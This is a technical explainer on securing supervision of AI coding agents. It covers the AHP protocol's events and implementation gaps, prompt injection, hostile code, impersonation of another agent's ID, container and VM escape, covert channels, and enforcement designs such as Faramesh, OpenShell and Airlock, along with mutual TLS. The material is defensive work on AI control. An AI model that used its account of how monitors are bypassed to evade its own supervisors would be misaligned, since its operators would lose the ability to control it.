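# Securing agent-supervision protocols: mutual TLS, per-event authorisation and sandboxing

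## What an agent-supervision protocol is

An agent-supervision protocol defines the format of the messages that pass between an autonomous AI agent and a supervisor, a separate component that decides what the agent may do. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools (run a shell command, edit a file, download a package) and act over many steps. Just before the agent acts, its software sends the supervisor an event, a structured message describing the intended action, and waits for a reply. The supervisor checks the event against a policy and returns a decision to allow the action, block it, change it, postpone it or refer it to a person.

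An agent's own software could do this checking, since agent frameworks generally have hooks where a developer can attach a rule. But a language model takes in web pages, source files and error messages, and any of that text can mislead it. A check inside the same program, with the same memory and credentials, may then fail too. A supervisor can run on a separate machine that another team controls. A shared protocol also avoids repeated work, because each framework has its own kind of hook and a company that runs three frameworks would otherwise have to write each safety rule three times.

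The Agent Harness Protocol (AHP), which A3S Lab publishes as open-source software, is one attempt at a common format. The guiding idea in *Agent Harness Protocol (AHP) v2.4*, its documentation on the Rust package site Docs.rs, is that "the component that acts should not be the only component that decides" whether an action is safe. In AHP, "harness" means the supervisor, but other people use the word for the software that runs the agent, which is a good reason to avoid it.

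AHP is a small project, and there is little sign that anyone outside A3S uses it. The only publicly documented integration appears to be with A3S Code, a coding agent from the same group, and A3S's *AHP Integration* warns users not to rely on policy behaviour until they have tested it against their own live server. Docs.rs' *Agent Harness Protocol (AHP) v2.3* names Claude Code, Codex and LangChain as examples of frameworks with incompatible hooks, which is not evidence that they adopted the protocol. Microsoft's Agent Host Protocol, used in VS Code, has the same initials but is unrelated. AHP is the example here because Docs.rs' *Agent Harness Protocol (AHP) v2.0*, a draft dated 10 March 2026, lists authentication, permissions for each type of event, encryption and sandboxing in one place.

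### One message from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent's only job is to fix a failing test in a project in `/workspace`. It is allowed to download libraries from one package registry and push its fix to one branch of the project's repository. A remote server supervises it. The agent has read the code and edited a file, and now it needs to run the tests.

The session began with a handshake. The agent's software sent its protocol version, the name and version of its framework, the event types it can produce, and identifiers for the session and the agent. The supervisor replied with its name, its capabilities and some limits. The sample reply in the 2.0 document sets a ten-second timeout and a maximum of 100 events per batch. Each side ignores capabilities it doesn't recognise, so old and new versions can work together. The sender fills in both identifiers as plain text, and nothing in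 the handshake proves that they are true.

For the test run, the agent's software sends a `pre_action` event. AHP uses JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling a procedure in another program by sending it a piece of structured text. The message would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-7",
  "method": "ahp/event",
  "params": {
    "event_type": "pre_action",
    "session_id": "repair-41",
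    "agent_id": "coder-3",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:15:00Z",
    "depth": 0,
    "payload": {
      "tool_name": "bash",
      "arguments": { "command": "cargo test" },
      "context": { "working_directory": "/workspace" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` near the top makes this message a JSON-RPC request, so the receiver must send a reply with the same `id`. A message without an `id` is a notification and gets no reply. AHP uses this difference for its main distinction between events. The agent sends a blocking event as a request and must wait for the decision, but sends every other event as a notification. The `depth` number is zero for an ordinary action. In the 2.0 document, higher numbers mark sub-agents so that a supervisor can treat them more strictly. In the 2.4 document, the number instead counts events that the agent raises while it is still handling an earlier decision, and a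 limit on it stops runaway loops.

The supervisor's policy engine reads the event. Its policy might be a list of permitted commands, a pattern match, or a second language model that judges the command. Here the policy permits tests, so the supervisor returns `allow` under `req-7`. The sample reply in the 2.0 document also includes the policy version and the names of the rules that applied, which will help anyone who later asks why a command was allowed.

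The agent's software then runs the command (AHP relies on the agent's side to obey the decision). When the tests finish, it sends a `post_action` notification with the exit code, the output and the time taken, and carries on without waiting. The supervisor can log this report, raise an alarm, or refuse the next action because of it, but it can't undo the test run. The report, including any logged copy, is the agent's own account of what happened.

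Most other events follow the same pattern. `pre_prompt` blocks the agent before it sends text to the language model, and `post_response` reports the model's response. Notifications mark the start and end of a session, errors, and a periodic heartbeat to show the agent is still running. An agent can also ask the supervisor a question with a `query`. With the handshake, that makes the ten core types of version 2.0. The version 2.4 table lists twenty, excluding the handshake and the query, and half of them block. The newer blocking events include ones for planning, reasoning, memory, rate limits and requests for confirmation. The newer notifications report the state of a run, the task list and the results of checks.

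This growth affects security. The 2.0 document suggested optional events such as `pre_file_write` and `pre_network_request`. The 2.4 table has neither, so a file edit and an upload would both arrive as `pre_action`, and the supervisor has to read the payload to tell them apart. Some of the newer replies also carry text. When the agent sends `memory_recall` or `context_perception`, the supervisor may return facts and file snippets for the agent to use. An impostor in the supervisor's place could therefore feed text to the model as well as approve bad actions.

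The ordinary gates, `pre_action` and `pre_prompt`, take one of five decisions:

| Decision | Effect | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | The action goes ahead | The agent runs the tests in `/workspace` |
| `block` | The agent drops the action and receives a reason | The agent tries to push to a branch outside its permission |
| `modify` | The agent runs a version that the supervisor has changed | The supervisor switches off downloads during the test run |
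| `defer` | The agent asks again after a delay | The agent has used up its downloads for the hour |
| `escalate` | A person decides | The proposed repair deletes the failing test |

Implementers can get these wrong. In 2.4 an `allow` may carry a changed payload, so software that checks only the decision may run the original command instead of the corrected one. The example client in the 2.0 document raises an error on `block` and returns the other four decisions as plain text. Anyone who copies it must still write the code that waits after a `defer` or an `escalate`. The other eight blocking events in 2.4 have their own kinds of reply. A `confirmation`, for instance, ends in approval, rejection or escalation.

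### Four adversaries

An attacker might want to make the coding agent do harm or to deceive the supervisor. What they can do depends greatly on their position in the system.

An outsider on the network can reach the path between the agent and the supervisor but holds no credentials for either. Events contain commands, file paths and program output, so reading them is useful to an attacker, and changing a `block` to an `allow` is much more useful. TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol behind https addresses) encrypts the traffic so that only the two ends can read it, and lets each end detect alterations. Encryption gives no protection if the other end is an impostor, so the ends also need authentication, which is proof of who is on the other side. In ordinary TLS only the server provides this proof, while in mutual TLS both sides do, each by showing that it holds the private key for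 a certificate.

Another agent is a harder case because it may have a right to use the same supervisor. Suppose a second team runs an agent that writes documentation. It authenticates as itself but could then send events under the coding agent's `agent_id` and so gain that agent's right to push code. Authorisation, the decision about what an identified party may do, therefore has to rest on the identity that the connection proved, not on the unverified `agent_id` in the message.

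The adversary can also be the coding agent itself, once prompt injection has misled it. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as a comment in the failing test or a library's manual, that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. (The 2.0 document also uses the phrase for a supervisor deliberately adding text to a prompt.) In this case the certificate is valid, the connection is private and the `agent_id` is true. The remaining defence is per-event authorisation, which checks each event against a policy instead of granting access once per connection. It would catch a push to the wrong branch but would probably miss a bad change pushed to the right one, since the policy permits that action and only the content is wrong.

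Hostile code is the worst of the four. The agent runs a library from the registry, or a test in the repository, that contains something harmful. A misled agent still reports its actions, because the software around the model keeps sending events, but hostile code doesn't have to report anything. The supervisor receives and allows one event, `cargo test`, and that permission covers whatever the tests then do to files, processes and the network. If the code can also read the agent's private key, it can act as the agent, and authentication is no longer useful to the supervisor. The defence is to isolate the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write, run, consume or contact, regardless of what anyone has approved.

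### What AHP states and what its code contains

The version 2.0 document makes some provision for each of the four cases, and the version 2.4 document makes much less. The table compares both documents with the package's source code. In the table, an API key and a bearer token are both credentials that work for whoever holds them. Stdio means the standard input and output streams of a process, which AHP uses by default when the agent starts its supervisor as a local program.

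| Control | Docs.rs, 2.0 document | Docs.rs, 2.4 document | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | One of five options, beside no authentication, API key, OAuth 2.0 and custom methods | Only API keys and bearer tokens; over WebSocket they travel in the URL query | 2.4.0 declares the setting; the HTTP client in 2.0.2 and 2.3.1 ignores it |
| Permissions per event type | A list of read and write rights for each type | Absent | No such check in the 2.0.2 or 2.3.1 server |
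| Encrypted stdio | Optional, with the libsodium library | Absent | In 2.3.1 the stdio setting holds a program and its arguments, with no key |
| Sandbox limits | Memory, processor share, network ranges, directories, depth of subprocesses | Absent | No such code in the 2.0.2 or 2.3.1 server |
| Signed logs | A signature on every logged event (HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519) | Absent; logging is the supervisor's business | No such code in the 2.0.2 or 2.3.1 server |

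The code suggests that A3S Lab didn't keep all the features when it shortened the description. The authentication file of release 2.4.0, Docs.rs' *a3s_ahp/auth.rs*, still declares a mutual TLS option, with fields for a certificate, a private key and a certificate authority. But the default is no authentication, and the file has ready-made functions only for that default, for API keys and for bearer tokens. The file's opening comment reads "Authentication and authorization", but it contains no authorisation code.

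In two earlier releases, Docs.rs' *a3s-ahp 2.0.2* and *a3s-ahp 2.3.1*, the HTTP client adds a header for an API key or a bearer token and skips every other authentication method without an error. A client configured for mutual TLS therefore never presents its certificate. If the server requires one, the connection fails and the operator finds out. Otherwise everything seems to work, but the supervisor has no proof of who is calling.

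The HTTP server in the same two releases accepts unencrypted traffic and checks no credentials, so it treats a request with a correct token the same as one with no token. The sample handshake in the 2.0 document includes a session token, but the server code on Docs.rs for 2.0.2 and 2.3.1 leaves that field empty and keeps no record of who has completed a handshake. The remote supervisor in the running example therefore needs something in front of it, such as a proxy that handles TLS and checks credentials, before it is exposed to a network. A3S's configuration example for A3S Code uses a plain `http://` address for a machine called `harness`, which may be fine within one host but is a poor template for other setups.

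For the remaining rows, the transport code of 2.3.1 on Docs.rs has no place for a stdio encryption key. Neither the list of build options for 2.0.2 nor the list of source files for 2.3.1 has an entry for permissions, sandboxing or signed logs.

Putting a WebSocket credential in the URL query is risky because proxies and other intermediaries often log full URLs. Developers of another Rust project stopped doing this for that reason, according to Docs.rs' *Module ws_ticket*. Their client now sends its key in a header, receives a single-use ticket that expires after 30 seconds, and puts only the ticket in the URL.

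Release 2.3.1 fixed other faults in 2.0.2. In the older release, if the supervisor's policy code returned an error on an event inside a batch, the server answered `allow`, so the action proceeded even though the check had not finished (failing open). Release 2.3.1 answers `block` instead (failing closed). It also refuses a blocking event that arrives as a notification, and it enforces the limits on depth and batch size that 2.0.2 only announced. The HTTP server in 2.0.2 accepted only requests, so `post_action` reports sent over HTTP probably never reached the policy code, and the client did not check whether they had. A defender would have seen a log of intended actions with no results. Release 2.3.1 accepts notifications over HTTP and includes a test for this.

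No later version seems to have restored the missing controls. In a copy dated 17 June 2026, Docs.rs' *Crate a3s_ahp* still described version 2.4 and advertised "Built-in authentication and encryption support". The encryption presumably comes from using an `https://` or `wss://` address.

The 2.0 document is a draft specification. Somebody could write a supervisor that does everything in it, but they would have to invent a fair amount. The document includes a permissions object and a sandbox object but shows no message that carries either one, so an agent and a supervisor from different developers would have no agreed way to exchange these objects.

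## Where decisions are enforced

A supervisor's decision has no effect until some component, called the enforcement point, stops the action or lets it through. In AHP, the enforcement point is the agent's own software. The version 2.4 documentation on Docs.rs states, "The agent owns enforcement of returned decisions." In the running example, the supervisor is on a remote server, so its `block` on a push to the wrong branch has to travel back to the agent's machine, where a few lines of code have to carry it out. Mutual TLS can prove that the `block` came from the real supervisor, and a good policy can make `block` the right answer, but neither helps if the code that receives the answer is faulty or if the push never went through that code.

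### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging enforcement points since 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a record of what that program may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements one. It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach a resource without being checked. It must be tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it controls can't alter it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can be sure that it meets the other two requirements.

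Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. An action that bypasses the mechanism may still appear in another system's records, such as a download in the registry's log with no matching event in the supervisor's. Tampering is harder to detect because a compromised component can keep sending reports that everything is normal. If the mechanism is too large, there is no sign of a problem until someone finds the bug.

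By this standard an AHP supervisor alone isn't a reference monitor. It checks messages about actions, and the actions themselves happen elsewhere.

### Inside the agent's process

The simplest enforcement point is a branch in the agent's program. In the sample client on Docs.rs, the program requests a decision on `cargo test`, and only some of the five possible decisions lead to code that runs the command. This defends against a misled model, because prompt injection can change the model's requests but not how the program handles the decision.

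The check does not stop hostile code in the project's tests, because the tests run as a separate process, normally under the agent's user account, and their system calls never pass through the check. A further weakness is that the sample client starts its own supervisor as a local program, `harness.py`. Unless the operator sets it up more securely, the supervisor runs under the same account as the agent, and anything that can edit `harness.py` can rewrite the policy.

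A hook in the agent framework is a function that the framework calls just before it runs a tool. If the hook also contains the rule, an outsider has no channel to attack and the framework doesn't have to wait for a remote answer. But a hook covers only the calls that the framework routes through it. It doesn't cover a library that a developer calls directly, or whatever a permitted shell command goes on to do.

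In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) makes the stronger claim that refusing an action at the moment of execution is "structurally impossible" for frameworks such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, because they coordinate how an agent reasons and are designed on the assumption that whatever it proposes may run. Fatmi's company makes an alternative, and his claim goes too far, because a hook that returns "no" before a tool runs has refused that call. But he is right that the framework can't control anything that reaches the resource by another route.

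In both arrangements, an attacker who controls the agent's process controls the enforcement point. An operator can detect the failure only from outside the process, by comparing the agent's events with the operating system's record of programs started, files changed and connections opened.

### A sidecar or proxy

A sidecar is a separate process that runs beside the agent, while a proxy sits on the path between the agent and a service. Either can have its own memory and user account, so a fault in the agent doesn't automatically spread to it. Either can enforce a decision only if the agent can't complete the action without it. If the agent holds the repository password and can reach the repository directly, it can bypass the sidecar.

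Faramesh enforces decisions in the executor, the component that carries out actions. The agent first submits its proposed action to the supervisor, which Fatmi calls the governor. The governor rewrites the action in a standard form, so that two requests with the same fields in a different order become identical, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result. It then evaluates the action against the current policy and system state, records the decision, and signs it together with the hash. The executor acts only when it receives a valid, unexpired signature for that exact action, so an agent can't bypass the governor or reuse an old approval for a different action.

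Fatmi describes deployments for a single agent, for several agents and for several organisations that share one installation, all with the same decision rules. His measurements come from one Apple M1 workstation, where the governor ran as a single process. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. The executor refused all 10,000 calls that skipped the governor and all 10,000 that reused an old approval for a new purpose. The system denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials of timeouts and emergency stops.

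Fatmi's coverage figures are hard to reconcile with these. He defines "coverage" as one minus the share of attempts that ended in an execution without a valid signed decision, and reports 0.9993 in normal use and 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts. By that definition, about 7 and 13 of every 10,000 attempts, respectively, led to actions that ran without authorisation. He attributes the gap to injected faults, malformed requests and test probes, but if the executor had rejected all of those, coverage would have been exactly 1. The definition may just be imprecise, but a buyer should ask, because the product depends on coverage being 1.

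This placement stops a misled agent from misusing any tool behind the executor and an outsider from forging an approval. It stops hostile code only where the executor is the sole route to the resource. For example, the tests can't push to the repository if only the executor has the password, but they can still delete files in `/workspace`. Other agents also remain a problem because the hash in Fatmi's sample trace covers the tool and its arguments but not the agent that asked, so the executor needs some other proof of identity. To defeat the design, an attacker must obtain the signing key, take over the governor or the executor, or find a second route to the resource. If all the parts run on one machine, administrator rights there are enough.

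### A separate container: OpenShell

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the rest of the machine. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, uses containers to separate the agent from its supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell's parts.

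Users interact only with the gateway, which they use to create an agent, supply its policies and credentials, and exchange messages with the agent. The gateway launches one supervisor for each agent. The supervisor checks every outgoing connection against the network policy, opens the approved connections itself and relays the data, so it both makes and enforces decisions about network traffic.

The agent runs in the sandbox as the child of a broker, a small process without special privileges. The broker uses seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that intercepts chosen requests from a program to the kernel, to catch each of the agent's network calls and forward it to the supervisor. It also uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a program to listed paths, to limit the files that the agent can touch. A fourth part, the compute driver, puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate runtimes,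 such as two containers, and closes every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

Suppose the agent in the running example downloads a library. The broker intercepts the call, and the supervisor finds the registry on its list and opens the connection. If hostile code in that library later takes over the broker, it can still reach the network only through the supervisor. Blocking all other network paths therefore matters more here than the broker does. In its guidance for operators, NVIDIA warns that without an isolated network a process "could connect directly to the internet, bypassing all policy enforcement". An operator would see that failure as traffic from the sandbox to any address other than the supervisor's. The file rules are weaker because Landlock restricts the agent and its child processes but not the broker, so code in control of the broker would escape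 those rules, though not the container.

This layout is recent. According to a May 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor "runs inside every sandbox workload". It started before the agent, fetched its settings from the gateway and launched the agent as a child process with fewer rights. The traffic proxy and the policy engine also ran in the sandbox, so an attacker who gained full control of the sandbox controlled all three. A November 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *OpenShell* instead advertises "enforcement outside the agent workload", and Abdollahi and colleagues treat separate containers as OpenShell's default.

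NVIDIA therefore moved the supervisor out of the sandbox sometime between May and November 2026, and the broker now does the work that has to stay beside the agent. The move may have come by the end of September, when NVIDIA launched the wider safety platform that includes OpenShell. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* lists the gateway, supervisor and sandbox as separate components but doesn't specify where the supervisor runs. Abdollahi and colleagues used version 0.1.2 of the supervisor, so that release presumably has the new layout. Anyone with an older installation would need to check where the supervisor runs before relying on the newer description.

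NVIDIA claims on its blog that an agent under OpenShell "cannot override policies, or leak credentials or private data, even if compromised". That seems fair for a misled model, at least with respect to the policies. Whether it holds for hostile code depends on how far the compromise goes. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may reach the supervisor in the other container. Lecture slides from UT Austin call the shared kernel the residual risk of this kind of sandbox and recommend a virtual machine where that risk is too great.

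### A separate virtual machine: Airlock

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel doesn't directly control anything outside the VM. But an ordinary VM depends on its host, because the hypervisor, the host software that runs VMs, can read the VM's memory and usually handles its disk and network traffic. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping from both containers and VMs, and they designed Airlock so that the supervisor would survive such an escape.

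Airlock uses two confidential VMs. In a confidential VM, the hardware hides memory and processor state from the host and other VMs. The workload VM holds the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker. The Airlock VM holds the supervisor, the gateway and the compute driver. The prototype builds on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a small piece of trusted firmware manages the memory of confidential VMs.

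The workload VM has two virtual devices, a socket and a file system, and the Airlock VM serves both. It has no network card or disk that it can use independently. The VMs exchange data through a region of memory that only they can read. When one VM writes data there, the firmware signals the other directly, whereas the usual method goes through the host.

Network requests go from the broker to the supervisor, as in OpenShell, and the supervisor opens approved connections from the Airlock VM's own network interface. File access differs more from OpenShell, because the workload VM's entire file system is in the Airlock VM, which checks requests against a list of readable and writable paths. Because this check happens outside the workload VM, it also restricts the broker and everything else in that VM. The policy engine fixes a program's rights when the program opens a file, not at each write,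 because the workload's kernel may hold later writes in memory before passing them on.

#### Attestation

The untrusted host starts both VMs, so each needs proof, through attestation, that it has the right partner. The firmware computes a hash of each VM's initial state, including its kernel and start-up options, and each VM gives the firmware a policy that names the other by its hash. The firmware compares the hashes in these policies with the ones it computed. If they match, it maps the shared memory into the two VMs, removes any memory that the workload VM shared with the host, and prevents new sharing. Nobody can change the policies after that.

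An outside verifier can then ask for an attestation token, a report that the firmware produces in answer to a fresh challenge. The verifier learns from the token which software runs in the Airlock VM, which workload it is paired with, and that the workload shares no memory with the host. The token doesn't prove that the agent is honest. It also doesn't prove that the software hasn't been compromised since it started, because the measurements describe its state at startup.

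#### Threat model

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the agent from the start, escape its sandbox, and run code in the workload VM's kernel. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and may collude with the agent. The researchers trust the hardware, the firmware (including their changes to it) and everything in the Airlock VM, and they rely on the user to choose the right policies.

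Under these assumptions, the policy still applies to file and network requests even after the whole workload VM is compromised. The workload can't read the credentials in the Airlock VM or alter the logs. The host can't read or change the traffic between the VMs.

Airlock does not cover physical attacks, flaws in the underlying hardware or firmware, denial of service, incorrect output from the agent, or misuse of remote services that the policy permits, such as pushing a harmful change to a permitted branch. It also leaves open some covert channels, which are hidden ways for the workload to signal to the host, such as through the timing of its requests. The design doesn't by itself protect stored data from someone who restores an old copy of the disk.

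The system's weak point by Anderson's standard is its size, because the trusted part contains far more code than anyone can test completely. The file policy engine has only 552 lines and the whole project adds about 12,600, but the trusted part also includes a full Linux kernel and the OpenShell supervisor.

#### Performance

Over 50,000 rounds, the signalling method's median round trip between the VMs took 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 microseconds for a method that goes through the host.

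The socket's baseline is two processes in a single VM. Short messages were slightly faster through Airlock (30.9 microseconds against 35.3 for 64 bytes), but a 256-kilobyte exchange took more than twice as long, and throughput fell by 51–70%. Separate containers in one VM stayed within 13% of the same baseline. Even Airlock's slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was more than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network card could carry, but the throughput loss would matter more on a server with a faster card.

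Abdollahi and colleagues report that file system performance fell by less than 15%. That figure excludes programs that save each small write to disk before continuing, as many databases do. In the test of this pattern, throughput fell by 35% and the median delay rose to 2.5 times the baseline.

The Airlock tests also included twelve agent tasks, each run six times. With Airlock, the mean time per task rose only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because over 70% of the time was spent waiting for the language model. Local work alone took 33% longer. Airlock's optional ledger of the agent's actions added about 4% to the total time. The runs measured only speed, not whether the agent's answers were correct.

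These timings are approximate because no commercial processor with CCA was available. The researchers checked that the system worked in QEMU, an emulator whose timings mean little, and measured speed on a low-cost Radxa board that imitates CCA in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. A more serious limitation is that the board lacks the hardware that enforces the isolation, so the tests couldn't show that the isolation holds. The argument that it does is plausible but rests on the design alone. Airlock doesn't yet run on AMD or Intel processors, and Abdollahi and colleagues say that a port would need help from both companies.

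NVIDIA is trying enforcement on separate hardware. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry, which runs on a data processing unit, a processor that handles network traffic. In one NVIDIA server design, this unit sits between the agent and its language model, and it can quarantine the agent if it tries to cross the agent's software boundary. At launch, Sentry worked only on NVIDIA's own servers, and HotHardware found few details of how the containment works. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that Airlock's checks could eventually move to such a unit.

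### Choosing a placement

Where decisions are enforced matters most when the threat is a misled agent or hostile code. Defence against an outsider or another agent depends a good deal on authentication, wherever the enforcement point is.

| Enforcement point | Outsider | Another agent | Misled agent | Hostile code | What an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process (AHP) | Only with an authenticated channel | No | Yes, for actions that its software reports | No | The agent's process; hostile code needs nothing more |
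| Framework hook | No channel to attack if the rule is local | No | Yes, for tools behind the hook | No | The agent's process; hostile code needs nothing more |
| Sidecar or proxy (Faramesh) | Can't forge an approval | Only with separate proof of identity | Yes, for tools behind the executor | Only where no other route exists | The signing key, governor or executor |
| Separate container (OpenShell) | Only with an authenticated channel | Each agent has its own supervisor | Yes, outside the permitted files and connections | Yes, while the kernel holds | The shared kernel or the supervisor |
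| Separate confidential VM (Airlock) | Yes, including a hostile host | The firmware admits only the paired VM | Yes, outside the permitted files and connections | Yes, even with control of the workload's kernel | The Airlock VM, the firmware or the hardware |

The mechanisms in the lower rows are harder to bypass but have less information about what the agent is doing. OpenShell and Airlock handle paths and connections, so if the agent deletes the failing test, they register only a permitted change to a file in `/workspace`. Only a check that receives the proposed action, as AHP's does, can identify that deletion and send it to a person. The coding agent therefore needs both its AHP supervisor and a stronger boundary underneath it.

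For each resource, that boundary should be at a component that would still refuse a bad request if all the code on the agent's side were hostile. For the push, the best choice is the repository server. If it accepts the agent's credential for one branch only, nothing that happens on the agent's machine can change another branch. For downloads, a supervisor outside the sandbox has to refuse bad requests, with no other network path open. For files, the sandbox should contain `/workspace` and the tools that the tests need, but no private keys.

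The coding agent runs libraries that its owners didn't write, so they can't rely on the agent's process or a framework hook alone. On a machine that does only this job and holds nothing else of value, separate containers in the newer OpenShell layout are a reasonable minimum. If the machine also runs other teams' agents or stores their credentials, a flaw in the shared kernel would expose those too, and the sandbox should move into an ordinary VM with the supervisor outside it. Airlock's design, which needs hardware that isn't available yet, is for owners who don't trust the host or who expect an agent capable of breaking out of an ordinary VM.

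## Authenticating agent and supervisor with mutual TLS

The coding agent's supervisor is on a remote server, so an outsider on the network between them can try to impersonate either one. Mutual TLS guards against this with certificates, which link names to public keys. In an opening handshake, each side proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificates, and each side accepts only those from a CA it trusts.

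### The handshake, message by message

The latest version of the protocol is TLS 1.3. Its specification is RFC 9846, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), which replaced RFC 8446. The agent acts as the client and the supervisor as the server. If the supervisor asks for a client certificate, a full handshake has ten messages:

| | Sender | Message | Content |
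|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | ClientHello | A random number, the encryption methods it supports, and its half of a key exchange |
| 2 | Supervisor | ServerHello | Another random number, the chosen method, and the other half of the key exchange |
| 3 | Supervisor | EncryptedExtensions | Remaining settings for the connection |
| 4 | Supervisor | CertificateRequest | A request for the agent's certificate, with the signature methods it accepts |
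| 5 | Supervisor | Certificate | The supervisor's certificate, with any others needed to trace it to the CA |
| 6 | Supervisor | CertificateVerify | A signature over a hash of all the messages so far, made with the supervisor's private key |
| 7 | Supervisor | Finished | A checksum of the handshake that depends on the shared secret |
| 8 | Agent | Certificate | The agent's certificate |
| 9 | Agent | CertificateVerify | The same kind of signature, made with the agent's private key |
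| 10 | Agent | Finished | The agent's own checksum |

After the second message, both sides can compute the same secret from the key exchange, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages can't. The two sides encrypt everything from the third message on, including the certificates.

Each side proves its identity with the signature in its CertificateVerify message, since anyone could present a copy of a certificate. The signature covers the random numbers and key exchange of the current connection, so one recorded from an earlier handshake won't verify. An attacker in the middle who ran a separate key exchange with each side couldn't relay the signatures either, because each would cover a different handshake from the one the recipient saw. The Finished messages confirm that both sides have the same secret and saw the same handshake.

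By the end of the handshake, the agent has proof that the other party holds the private key for a certificate from a trusted CA. The agent's software must also check that the name in the certificate is the supervisor's. Otherwise, anyone with a certificate from the same CA could impersonate the supervisor. The supervisor has equivalent proof about the agent, but it often has no particular name to check for. It identifies the agent from the certificate and then has to decide what that agent may do.

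An agent without a certificate can send an empty Certificate message, and TLS lets the supervisor either continue or refuse. Server software usually has one setting that requests a client certificate and another that requires it. With the first setting, a caller without a certificate can still open an encrypted connection, so everything appears to work even though the supervisor hasn't authenticated the caller.

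A refusal can also be confusing to diagnose. The agent may start sending events as soon as it has sent its Finished message, before the supervisor's refusal of its certificate arrives. Its log may therefore show a successful connection followed by an error when it first tries to read a reply, which looks like a network fault.

### Issuing certificates to agents

A company that runs its own agents should run a private CA. Public CAs issue certificates to anyone who controls a domain name, so a supervisor that trusted them would have only the name check to keep strangers out. The company can keep the private CA's root key offline and use it to certify a second, online CA that issues the everyday certificates. If an attacker takes over the online CA, the company can replace it without changing the root certificate that every machine trusts. Each certificate should state whether it is for a client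 or a server, so that an agent's certificate can't pass for the supervisor's even if an agent skips the name check.

Every running agent needs its own name, which goes in a certificate field called the subject alternative name. The name can be a DNS name or a URI. SPIFFE, a standard for naming running software, uses URIs such as `spiffe://example.org/agent/coder-3`, where `example.org` is the organisation's trust domain and `/agent/coder-3` identifies the program. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, includes the project, the sandbox and the individual execution in the SPIFFE name in its identity tokens, so someone reading a log can distinguish two executions in the same sandbox.

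The first certificate is the hardest to issue safely. The agent's side generates a key pair and sends the CA the public key in a certificate request. The CA must get the agent's name from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the platform's record that it started `coder-3` in a particular container. If the CA copied the name from the request, any agent could get a certificate for any name.

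#### Short lifetimes

Suppose the company has 200 agents with one-hour certificates, and each agent renews every 30 minutes. Each agent then needs 48 certificates a day, so the CA must issue 200 × 48 = 9,600 a day, or one every nine seconds on average. This is a light load for a server, but renewal has to be automated. Agents that start together will renew together unless each adds a random delay.

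If agents renew their one-hour certificates at the halfway point, a CA failure will stop them from making new connections after about 30 to 60 minutes, which leaves some time to repair the CA. In a system that fails closed, they must then stop work, so the agents can't be much more reliable than the CA. A supervisor whose clock is an hour fast will also reject every one-hour certificate as expired.

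Short certificate lifetimes make a stolen key useless sooner. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, the one-hour certificate has 45 minutes left on average and 60 at most. With a one-year certificate that the agent keeps until it expires, the thief has six months on average and a year at most, unless somebody notices the theft.

These figures assume that the agent generates a new key at each renewal and that the thief no longer has access to the machine. A thief who still has access can copy the next key too. The CA must also require more than the old key before it issues a new certificate, or the thief can renew as well. Short lifetimes limit how long an attack can last but do little to prevent early damage, because 45 minutes is more than enough time to push a bad change.

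TLS checks a certificate's expiry time only during the handshake. A WebSocket connection that opens a minute before the certificate expires could stay open for days, so the supervisor should close each connection when its certificate expires. It should apply the same limit to session resumption, which lets a client reconnect with a secret from an earlier connection instead of presenting its certificate again. TLS 1.3 allows this for up to seven days.

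#### Revocation and replacement

A CA can revoke a certificate before it expires by publishing a list of revoked certificates or answering queries about individual ones. In both cases, the supervisor needs a rule for what to do when it can't get this information. Refusing the connection is safer, but then an outage in the revocation service can stop every agent.

One-hour certificates allow a simpler way to revoke an agent's access. The operator adds the agent's name to the supervisor's deny list, closes the agent's open connections and has the CA refuse to renew its certificate. The deny list takes effect immediately, and the certificate expires within an hour.

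The online CA's certificate needs to be replaced periodically. Supervisors and agents must be able to verify the new certificate before the CA starts using it, and must keep accepting the old one until the last certificate signed under it has expired. After the switch, this overlap lasts as long as the lifetime of the certificates the CA issues, which could be an hour or a year.

### Checking the `agent_id`

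The handshake gives the supervisor a proven name to compare with the `agent_id` in each event. If the documentation agent poses as the coding agent, for instance, its certificate is for `writer-1` but its events include these fields:

```json
{
  "event_type": "pre_action",
  "agent_id": "coder-3",
  "session_id": "repair-41"
}
```

The supervisor should look up permissions under the name in the certificate and refuse any event whose `agent_id` doesn't match that name. One connection can carry many events, so the supervisor has to check each one, including every event in a batch. It should also record which certificate opened a session and refuse events for that session sent under any other certificate. If sub-agents share their parent's connection, the supervisor can also accept IDs that begin with the parent's name.

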